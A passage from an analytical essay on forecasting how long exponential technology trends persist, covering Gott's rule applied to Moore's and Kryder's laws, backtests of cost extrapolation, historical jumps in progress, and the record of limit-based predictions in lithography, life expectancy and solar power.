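Applying the rule at a fixed date, such as 1990, avoids the problem of late naming. The clock speed trend was then 19 years old, and the rule would have been right about it, with a 50% interval from 1996 to 2047. It would have been wrong about computing efficiency, where the trend broke in 2000, five years before the interval began. For disk density, the rule is right if the trend ended with the slowdown around 2010, but wrong if it ended with IBM's acceleration in about 1990. The two-year doubling of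 transistors was 15 years old, with an interval from 1995 to 2035. The rule is right if the doubling is measured by density, which has slowed, but the number of transistors per chip might outlast the interval. Depending on these choices, the rule is right for one to three of the four trends.

### Why six cases are too few

The six trends lasted roughly 16, 26, 29, 54, 54 and 73 years, using the earlier end dates for Dennard scaling and clock speed and the last record for airspeed. The average is 42 years. Even if these were a random sample of trends with the same constant hazard, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean lifetime would run from 22 to 114 years. Six lifetimes are also too few to show whether the hazard rises or falls with age, which is what a forecaster would most want to learn from them.

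The six cases are also not independent, because Dennard scaling, clock speed and computing efficiency all broke within a few years of each other when voltages stopped falling. If those three breaks count as one event, only four cases remain, and the upper end of the confidence interval is about eight times the lower end instead of five. How each law is defined matters about as much. Replacing the 16 years of annual doubling with the 61 years from 1959 to the slowdown of 2020 raises the average from 42 years to almost 50.

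The choice of cases can also bias the result in either direction. Named laws probably last longer than most trends, because short-lived trends don't get named. AI Impacts looked for trends with sudden jumps, and found that 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump worth ten years of normal progress. It warns that this share is a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are, because it didn't choose the trends at random.

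The formula for using past cases also counts trends that are still running. The two-year doubling of transistor counts began in about 1975 and still continued in 2015, so it adds 40 years but no break. The total is then 292 years and six breaks, which gives a mean lifetime of 49 years. The mean would be 42 years if the trend were left out or counted as having ended in 2015.

A similar bias affects the scoring of prediction intervals. A trend that is still running counts as a miss once it outlasts the interval's upper limit, as the looser version of Moore's law did in 1983. Until then its result is undecided, so a researcher who scores only finished trends will over-represent those that broke early.

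### How a broad law outlives a narrow one

Many long exponential trends consist of a series of S-curves, each of which starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Burg and Ausubel fit six of them to the density of Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years means doubling every 33 months, the same rate they get by fitting a single exponential to the data from 1973 onwards. The long trend can therefore look steady even though growth almost stops every few years.

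They tentatively link the waves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate in the early 1970s and deep-ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s. The number of waves is less certain. In their statistical comparison, which penalises complicated models, two S-curves score clearly better than a pair of exponentials, but six score better than two by a smaller margin. The data also come from one line of companies, so some of the steps may only reflect when Intel released new products.

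Disk drives show the same pattern. *Seventy Years of Magnetic Disk Drive Technology* describes how the industry once expected recording density to reach a fundamental limit at 36 billion bits per square inch. The physics behind that estimate was correct for the existing design, but engineers changed how they scaled the devices and eventually stood the magnetised regions on end instead of laying them flat. Density went on to exceed 130 billion bits per square inch. The trend for the original recording method ended as predicted, while disk density overall kept growing.

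If a trend is built like this, it is most likely to fail at a handover, when one technology is exhausted and the next has to be ready. The chips in Burg and Ausubel's data had come through five handovers by 2013, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6/7 chance that the next will also succeed. Gott's rule gives a 54-year-old trend the same chance of lasting nine more years. The two agree because nine years is the average length of the six waves so far. But neither calculation uses the shape of the latest wave, which gave warning of the slowdown by taking 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, compared with 4.9 to 7.5 years for the earlier waves.

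Chip companies also worked to keep each new generation on schedule. From the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association published a road map of what each generation required and when, and Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because any company that didn't keep to the predicted pace would fall behind. Belief can't be the whole explanation, because, as The Technium points out, disk density had been growing exponentially for decades before anyone named the trend. Keeping to the pace was also expensive. Moore recalled that a typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost $12,000 in 1968 and expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years of 1995. That thousandfold rise in under 30 years would be a doubling about every three years, and he doubted that the industry's revenue could keep up for long.

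A broad law can also survive because people change what they measure. Moore observed that by 1995 "Moore's Law" had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The Technium says that Moore's law, suitably redefined, "will never end". If people can switch to a new measure whenever the old one stalls, the law's prediction cannot fail. A fair test requires the forecaster to choose the measure before the trend breaks.

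The choice matters because a broad trend may be no use to someone who depends on a narrow one. When clock speeds stalled, chipmakers used their extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. Total computing power kept growing, but software that could use only one core gained much less from each new generation. By contrast, the end of Kryder's law made little difference to people who only wanted to store more files, because the capacity of the largest hard disks doubled between 2016 and 2021 even though density barely rose.

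## Backtests of extrapolation across many technologies

Backtests on large collections of ordinary trends give a better idea of how reliable extrapolation usually is than six famous trends can. A researcher picks a past date, fits a trend to the data available then, forecasts the following years and compares the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for every possible date in every series gives thousands of forecast errors, many of them for products such as polystyrene, beer and aluminium.

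In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) backtested extrapolation on 53 technologies from a Santa Fe Institute database. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. In most cases they measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity.

### A random walk with a constant drift

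Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. In Farmer and Lafond's basic model, y changes each year by a constant drift, μ, plus a random shock, n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

A drift of −0.10 means costs fall by about 10% a year. The shocks have a standard deviation of K, and their effects are permanent, so after a bad year costs resume falling from the new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

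The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they estimate it as the average yearly change over the last m years. They then extend the trend at that rate from the latest cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Over a horizon of τ years, τ new shocks accumulate, which adds τK² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, because it is an average of m noisy changes. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, so it contributes τ² times as much variance after τ years. Altogether,

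variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Dividing by τ² gives the variance of the error in the average growth rate, K² × (1/τ + 1/m). This expression is symmetric in m and τ because the average rates over the last m years and the next τ years are both noisy samples of the same underlying rate.

### Forecast horizon and length of record

The two sources of error are equal when τ = m, which is when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. At shorter horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks and grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. At longer horizons, most of it comes from misjudging the growth rate and grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. The longer the record, the further ahead a trend can be extrapolated before this faster growth in error takes over.

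The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) for a technology with a K of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules. An error of 2 means the actual cost is twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical error with a 10-year record | Typical error with a 40-year record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
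| 40 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

Thirty extra years of data cut the typical error of a 40-year forecast by more than half, but they barely improve a five-year forecast, because no amount of past data can predict future shocks.

This resembles the Lindy effect, since a longer record lets a forecaster predict further ahead. If the horizon is Y times the length of the record, future shocks account for 1/(1 + Y) of the variance, which is also the chance, under Gott's rule, that a trend survives that long. But in Farmer and Lafond's model every trend is certain to survive, because μ never changes. A longer record helps by providing more data about a fixed rate, and it would help just as much if old trends were no more likely to last than young ones.

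The length of the record can also differ from the trend's age. Someone with ten years of data on a century-old technology has an m of 10.

### How large the errors were

Farmer and Lafond found that errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicted, and shrank as the fitting window lengthened from 4 to 16 years. If growth rates often changed, errors would have grown faster with the horizon, and adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some trends did break, and the measured errors include the effects, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is fairly good evidence that once a technology is improving steadily, its rate of improvement tends to persist for a decade or so.

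The basic model underestimated the squared errors by a factor of about two. Farmer and Lafond corrected this by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, a figure they chose to match the errors. The average carry-over in the series was only about 25%, too low to explain the errors. Changes in the underlying growth rate would also make errors larger, so the 63% may partly reflect such changes.

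The choice of technologies made forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and Brazilian ethanol. A forecaster partway through those records couldn't have known to leave them out. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of the "vast majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The backtest therefore measures how well extrapolation works only for technologies that turned out to improve.

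A few long series also supply many of the forecasts. Judging by the lengths of the series, American milk production alone accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts. Only nine technologies have enough data for a 20-year forecast, and milk provides 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference. Even so, the test of 20-year extrapolation is much weaker than the total number of forecasts suggests.

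At long horizons, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast. The difference was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but there was evidence of a difference at longer horizons. One would expect this if some of the trends were starting to flatten.

### Whether time or production drives progress

A forecast that extends a growth rate into the future assumes that progress depends on elapsed time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that it depends on experience, with costs falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forecasters call this relationship Wright's law or an experience curve, and they often use "Moore's law" for any steady exponential improvement over time. If production slows down, costs fall more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

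*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Across the formulas, the square root of the error in log cost grew by about 0.025 per year of forecast horizon. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

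A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but produced large, inconsistent errors when used to forecast. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, which means fitting a model to noise. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, by Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, also attributes unreliable energy forecasts to overfitting, as well as to biased data selection.

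*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains why the laws nearly tie. Production of most improving technologies grows roughly exponentially, and adding it up smooths out yearly fluctuations. If production grows by 10% a year on average, the growth rate of the cumulative total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of yearly production. Cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, which makes it almost interchangeable with time as a predictor, and the variance of the error is again proportional to τ + τ²/m.

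In Lafond and colleagues' backtest on 51 technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. They also used the average carry-over measured in the series, 19%, instead of choosing a value to fit the errors, and still found the errors compatible with their model. This partly answers the doubt about Farmer and Lafond's 63%. But Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because their data came from published experience curves and researchers may prefer to publish curves that look good.

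Way and colleagues applied the experience-curve method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (devices that use electricity to make hydrogen). For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% forecast intervals. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because their cost record was short and volatile, but the intervals were wide enough to allow for the larger errors.

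*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) shows that forecasts from the time trend and Wright's law should diverge when deployment growth slows. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Extending the time trend gives a median solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law with slower deployment gives $12 to $15. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

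Extrapolation can also fail when the parts of a total cost improve at different rates, because the total cannot then keep falling at one exponential rate, however long it has done so. Wind turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A forecast based on how long the total has been falling would miss this slowdown, which is visible in the components.

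### Jumps and upward breaks

In a random walk, a sudden advance is an unusually large shock. AI Impacts looked for such advances in 38 trends from 21 case studies. For each new record, its researchers calculated how many years earlier it came than it would have at the previous rate of progress. For example, if a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

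*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, the power of explosives per unit weight had risen from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 times that of TNT.

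The researchers chose the trends by starting with possible jumps they knew of, found online or received as suggestions after offering a bounty, then looking for measures that might show them. Twelve of the 38 trends had a clear jump of more than a century, and the average rate was about one such jump per thousand years of a trend's history, or a 1% chance in any decade. That rate could be too high for a typical trend, because the researchers started with possible jumps. It could also be too low for a modern trend, because some histories cover thousands of years of sparse data and most jumps came after 1800.

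Jumps often coincide with lasting increases in a trend's growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new compound raised the record to more than 90 kelvin, and the rate of progress increased to 5.7 degrees a year. A forecaster who added the jump and then extended the old rate would still have underestimated later progress. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster growth a quick observation that needs checking.

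When jumps are measured in years of progress, they are much easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. A century of progress multiplies a quantity by 2.7 at 1% a year, but by about 400 trillion at 40% a year. A fast trend could therefore speed up a lot without coming near the threshold, so the study provides little evidence about how often fast trends accelerate.

The results also depend on the assumed shape of the trend and on what the researchers measured. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. Trends in features of individual products, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, compared with 0.7 for trends in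 other measures.

Some jumps in a broad trend happen when a smooth, narrower trend crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes gradually got faster and flew further, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When one managed it in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace suggests that someone following rocket speeds could have foreseen the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. Chips and disk drives showed the opposite pattern, in which a broad trend stayed fairly smooth while the technologies underneath it rose and levelled off.

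### How a forecast can succeed after the trend has ended

Backtests show how large an error to expect at a given horizon, but not when a trend will break. Prices can stay inside a well-calibrated forecast interval for many years after a trend has ended. Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year from 2013, with a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If prices had stopped falling in 2013, they would have stayed inside the forecast's central 90% range until about 2030.

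One alternative is to use a model in which growth ends, though the forecaster must still estimate when. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 histories of growing technologies and kept only those that covered a complete S-curve. Farmer and Lafond had instead excluded technologies that never improved much. Wagenvoort found that standard methods tend to set the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. Using patterns shared across technologies, he obtained well-calibrated forecasts, but the uncertainty remained large. His 90% interval for world solar output in 2050 spans a factor of 36.

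### Growth rates beyond the sample

Most of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies improved slowly. Only five had costs that fell faster than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs. On average, K was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly fall in log cost.

Suppose a technology has improved by 65% a year (0.5 in log terms) for ten years. This relationship gives it a K of 0.4. Ten more years at the same rate would bring a 148-fold improvement. The typical error is a factor of six, so an improvement between 25-fold and 890-fold would be unsurprising. Allowing for carry-over between years would widen the range further.

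Many technologies may lie outside the range of these tests. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patterns of citations between US patents to estimate yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technology fields. The estimates run from 1.9% to 228.8%, and most of the fastest fields are in software. Researchers had reliable direct measurements for only about 30 fields, which covered less than 15% of patents.

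The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's backtest was DNA sequencing, where a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much each year as the year before. Its record was only 13 years long, so it provided only 28 of the 6,391 forecasts. A forecaster who applies the same error formula to a quantity that quadruples every year has to assume that the formula holds for faster growth than any in the backtest.

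## How predictions based on limits have fared

Forecasters can use Farmer and Lafond's error formula to estimate how far a trend may stray, but it includes no reason for the trend to stop. People who expect a trend to stop usually name a limit it is about to reach. Many of these predictions failed within a few years, but some limits did hold. A forecaster who can recognise in advance which limits will hold has useful information beyond the trend's age.

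### Four kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | Example | What could move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws of physics | The smallest image a lens can focus is proportional to the wavelength of the light | Nothing, though a different technique may escape it |
| Present technique | In the late 1970s, chipmaking machines used small lenses | Better engineering |
| Resources and money | X-ray sources strong enough for chipmaking were almost unaffordable | Investment, cheaper inputs, substitutes |
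| Demand | After 1976, nobody had enough reason to pay for faster jet aircraft | New uses, subsidies, higher incomes |

Forecasts often mix these kinds of limits. A forecaster can easily start from a law of physics, fill in numbers that describe present technique, and then treat the answer as if it followed from physics alone.

### The repeated death of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting the image of a template through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating, a process called optical lithography. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), the business scholar Rebecca Henderson reports that experts had confidently predicted the process's obsolescence since 1977, but it still dominated the industry 17 years later.

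The forecasts relied on the Rayleigh criterion, a law of optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens. The factor k₁ depends on the lens, the coating and how tightly the factory controls its process. In the late 1970s, experts put k₁ at about 1, the largest practical numerical aperture at 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength at about 240 nanometres. These numbers give a limit of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

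The figure of 0.167 came partly from the depth of focus chipmakers wanted, which was three times the size of the smallest feature. Depth of focus is the range of heights within which the image stays sharp. It equals 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², so a larger aperture resolves finer detail but has a shallower depth of focus. With k₁ at 1, the chipmakers' target requires an aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167. The machines of the time also focused light with mirrors, which made larger apertures very difficult.

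The Rayleigh criterion held, but the numbers changed. From 1978, new machines used glass lenses instead of mirrors, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon found ways to make these lenses much larger. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the feature size. Better coatings and process control reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. Even without a shorter wavelength, the limit fell by a factor of five:

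| Numerical aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature at 240 nanometres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 microns |
| 0.43 | 0.8 | 0.45 microns |
| 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.28 microns |

By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns, which chipmakers were due to reach in three or four years. Optical methods passed that limit too. Resor, writing in a semiconductor trade magazine, describes a later industry road map that gave optical methods two more generations, at 0.15 and 0.13 microns, before another method would have to take over at 0.10 microns, but he adds that the road map "didn't last long". According to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, chipmakers eventually used optical methods to reach what they call the 14-nanometre generation.

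Belief in these limits was expensive, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The engineer Fabian Pease recalls that electron beams could draw lines finer than 100 nanometres in 1960 and features of 10 nanometres three years later. But he notes that despite their better resolution, electron beams and X-rays failed to displace optical methods in factories, even after costly programmes to introduce them. A fine electron beam draws too slowly to compete on output. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they would have had to reach about 0.1 microns to replace the improved optical ones.

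Henderson also warns about hindsight. If X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have explained the change with the Rayleigh criterion, and it would have looked predictable from physics.

### Ceilings on life expectancy

In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated how far death rates could fall at each age "in the light of present knowledge". He concluded that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years, at a time when the US figure was about 57. But Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) point out in *Broken limits to life expectancy* that women in New Zealand's non-Maori population, for whom Dublin had no data, had already reached a life expectancy of 65.93 years in 1921.

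Later ceilings did little better. In 1990 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues argued that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without a breakthrough in slowing ageing. Japanese women passed that mark in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel calculate that the ceilings published from Dublin's to Olshansky's were exceeded an average of five years after publication. That average omits some more recent ceilings that had not been exceeded by 2002, so it makes the record look somewhat worse than it was.

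Oeppen and Vaupel recommended extrapolation instead. Women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen almost linearly, by 0.243 years per year, from about 45 years in 1840 to almost 85. If that continued, it would reach 100 in about six decades. In the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, a critic said the two were "completely ignoring the biology". Gott's rule would have supported extrapolation, giving the 160-year-old trend an 87% chance of lasting until 2025.

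The trend slowed soon after its best-known description appeared, as the trend in disk density had. News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women* puts Japanese women's life expectancy at 87.33 years in 2025, still the highest of any country. The straight line implied a record of about 90½ years by then. Japanese women gained about two and a half years in that time, less than half of what the line implied.

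### A slowdown without a ceiling

Olshansky thinks the slowdown confirms his 1990 argument. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a study of the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Euronews (2024) reports that the average gain in life expectancy fell from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions, perhaps because their large gains came later.

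Olshansky's 1990 cap on life expectancy at age 50 failed for Japanese women within six years. But he also thought it "highly unlikely" that average life expectancy would exceed 85, and in Japan the average of the figures for women and men was still 84.3 in 2025. He now describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. The biologist William Mair agrees with that description, and argues in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that past data can't show whether the barrier can be broken, because no health measure between 1990 and 2019 was aimed at slowing ageing itself.

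Better evidence about the slowdown comes from following people by year of birth. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers 23 rich countries. In the leading country, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, a slowdown of 37% to 52%.

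Because longevity forecasts have so often been too low, Andrade and colleagues backtested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938. Some of the methods underestimated how long those people would live. In the leading country, the past errors were 13% to 79% as large as the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method. Bias could therefore explain much of the forecast slowdown under the worst method, but little of it under the best.

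The explanation for the slowdown is more persuasive than the forecasts. In Switzerland, 54% of the slowdown comes from smaller gains in survival before the age of five, and 70% from smaller gains before 20. People born in 2000 had already passed those ages, so this part of the slowdown has already been observed. Falling death rates among young children used to add 0.24 years of life expectancy with each birth year, but they have added only 0.07 since 1939 because so few young children now die. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the total gain would be 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 in the earlier period.

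*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average gains shrank after 2005, but the regions with the highest life expectancy kept gaining about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 months for women. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that human life expectancy hasn't reached its limits. They may be right, but the gain for women is only half the pace that Oeppen and Vaupel wanted to extrapolate, so the trend broke in these regions even though life expectancy kept rising.

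### Solar power and birth rates

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, became known for expecting the growth of solar power to level off. A study described by pv magazine examined every *World Energy Outlook* that the agency published from 1993 to 2022. It found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that they greatly underestimated solar growth. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart in which successive outlooks projected that yearly solar installations would level off at about their current rate, while actual installations kept rising.

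The levelling-off now seems to have arrived. In October 2025 the agency expected installations of nearly 600 gigawatts that year and slightly fewer between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The agency later put the 2025 figure at 634 gigawatts, so it had underestimated solar once again, even with less than three months of the year left. But it now expects only 547 gigawatts in 2026, a fall of 14% and the first in over a decade, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The research firm BloombergNEF also missed the fall, forecasting 649 gigawatts as late as August 2026 before cutting the figure to 556.

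The limit is mostly demand, as the panels themselves have kept improving. China, which installed over 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, changed its rules so that producers must sell their power on the open market, at far lower prices than before. BloombergNEF also sees several large markets reaching saturation, with operators having to switch panels off more often to avoid overloading the grid.

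The International Energy Agency expects the world to add 3.6 terawatts of solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The world had just over 3 terawatts at the end of 2025 (Casey, 2026, *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*). Total capacity would therefore roughly double in six years, but its growth rate would fall from more than 25% a year to about 10%.

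Astral Codex Ten finds the same pattern in United Nations projections of birth rates. In countries where the birth rate has been falling steadily, successive projections show the fall slowing almost at once, but the actual rate keeps falling. A steady fall has to slow eventually, since a birth rate can't go below zero, but the UN had no good way to predict when. The fall may recently have slowed in South Korea, but not yet in Colombia or Chile.

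These records exaggerate how often predictions based on limits fail. Suppose someone predicts every year that a trend will end within twelve months. A trend that lasts four years produces three failed predictions and one success, while one that lasts forty produces 39 failures and one success. Long trends therefore account for most of the failures, and they are also the trends people write about. Astral Codex Ten chose solar power and birth rates as examples of mistaken forecasts, so these examples can't show how often such forecasts are mistaken.

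### What the better predictions had in common

Dublin's limit of 64.75 years and the lens aperture limit of 0.167 were both close to the best achieved, or thought to have been achieved, at the time. Henderson thinks experts made this mistake because years of small improvements to one design had left them with assumptions they no longer noticed. For example, chipmakers' need for a generous depth of focus came from how factories worked at the time, and they could give it up when they had a reason to.

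Moore's 1975 forecast was better because he split the growth in components per chip into its sources and measured how much each could still contribute. Andrade and colleagues similarly split life expectancy by age. In a related calculation for the countries in their 2024 study, Olshansky and his colleagues found that eliminating every death before age 50 would add at most 1.5 years to life expectancy, less than the straight-line trend since 1840 would add in a decade.

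Even when a source of growth has been measured well, another can replace it. Bonnet and colleagues recall that in the 1960s, after rich countries had nearly wiped out many infectious diseases, many people thought that death rates had little further to fall. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought large new gains. Predicting a lasting slowdown therefore requires judging both that one source of growth is running out and that no other can grow fast enough to make up for it. The second judgement is much harder because it concerns inventions that don't yet exist.

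Voltage and heat, which ended Dennard scaling and the growth of clock speeds, were harder limits to get around. Leakage rose exponentially as voltages fell, and no replacement restored either trend. A limit set by a steep physical penalty is probably harder to engineer around than one set by a customary safety margin, but a few cases classified in hindsight can't establish this as a rule.

A visible slowdown is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks. Singh and colleagues note that progress in lithography seemed to flatten but the slowdown didn't last, and warn that short stretches of a noisy exponential can resemble S-curves. The slowdown in life expectancy is stronger evidence because it has an identified cause.

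### How long until a trend reaches its limit

Suppose that a quantity now stands at x, multiplies by g every year and has a limit at L. It reaches the limit when x × gᵗ = L, so

years left = ln(L/x) / ln(g)

If the estimate of L is ten times too low, the trend can continue for ln(10)/ln(g) years longer than predicted. This delay depends only on the growth rate:

| Growth | Years added by a tenfold error in the limit |
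| --- | --- |
| Fivefold every year | 1.4 |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 |
| 10% a year | 24 |
| 2% a year | 116 |

Limits therefore give more precise predictions for fast trends than for slow ones. If a limit lies between 100 and 10,000 times the present level, a quantity that grows fivefold a year will reach it in 2.9 to 5.7 years. One that doubles every two years will take 13 to 27 years, a range too wide to help much in planning. By comparison, Gott's 50% interval for any seven-year-old trend, fast or slow, is 2⅓ to 21 more years.

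Life expectancy rises linearly, so the time it will take to reach a ceiling is (L − x) divided by the yearly gain, where L is the ceiling and x is current life expectancy. At a gain of 0.243 years per year, each year of error in the ceiling moves the predicted date by about four years, so even a biologist with an accurate estimate of the ceiling would have had trouble predicting when the trend would end.

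The formula assumes full-speed growth right up to the limit. In the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When the quantity starts far below the ceiling, the formula gives the date at which it reaches half the ceiling and its growth rate has halved. The growth rate will have fallen by a tenth ln(9)/ln(g) years earlier, which is 1.4 years for fivefold yearly growth and 6.3 years for a doubling every two years. Slower trends therefore give a longer warning, if forecasters can distinguish the slowdown from noise.

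Limits can also change. If L grows by a factor of h each year, the time left becomes ln(L/x) / (ln(g) − ln(h)). A limit that rises by 20% a year more than doubles the time left for a quantity that doubles every two years, but adds only about an eighth for one that grows fivefold each year.

In lithography, the limit moved about as fast as the trend. Between 1977 and 1994, the announced limit fell from 1.44 to about 0.2 microns, halving roughly every six years. By Henderson's figures, features shrank from 10–15 microns in the late 1960s to well under one micron in 1994, halving every six or seven years on average. With g and h nearly equal, the formula gives a very long time left, whereas a forecaster who treated the limit as fixed would always have put it a few years away.

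### Combining a limit with a trend's age

Astral Codex Ten recommends the Lindy effect only for a process that nobody understands, and a model of the causes wherever one is available. For most trends, forecasters understand some of the causes but not all. One way to use both kinds of knowledge is to suppose that a trend can end in two ways: it can reach a limit that the forecaster knows about, or it can break for some other reason. If Gott's rule describes the other reasons, and the two are independent,

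P(lasting t more years) = *a*/(*a* + t) × P(no known limit binds within t years)

Gott's rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 7/11 chance, or about 0.64, of lasting at least four more years. If a forecaster puts the chance that no known limit will stop the trend in that time at 0.7, the combined chance is 0.64 × 0.7, or about 0.45.

The 0.7 should come from an estimate of the limit and a realistic range around it. Suppose the forecaster's best guess is that the limit lies 2,000 times above the present level, and the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is a factor of ten. Four years of fivefold annual growth multiply a quantity by 625, and the chance that the limit is higher than this is about 0.7. A quantity that doubles every two years grows only fourfold in the same period, so the limit has almost no chance of stopping its growth in that time,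 and the forecast depends almost entirely on the trend's age. Since the known failures came mostly from underestimating what better technique could do, the range should extend especially far upward for limits that depend on present technique.

Multiplying the two chances assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. If the same conditions tend to protect a trend from both dangers, the combined chance is higher than 0.45 and could be as high as 0.64. If a trend that escapes one danger is more likely to meet the other, the combined chance is lower than 0.45 and could be as low as 0.34. Growth itself links the dangers in this second way, because a trend that avoids every other kind of break will approach its limit sooner than one that has slowed down. The forecaster can account for this by estimating the 0.7 on the assumption that growth continues at its present rate until a limit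 stops it. The multiplication is then correct whether or not the dangers are independent.

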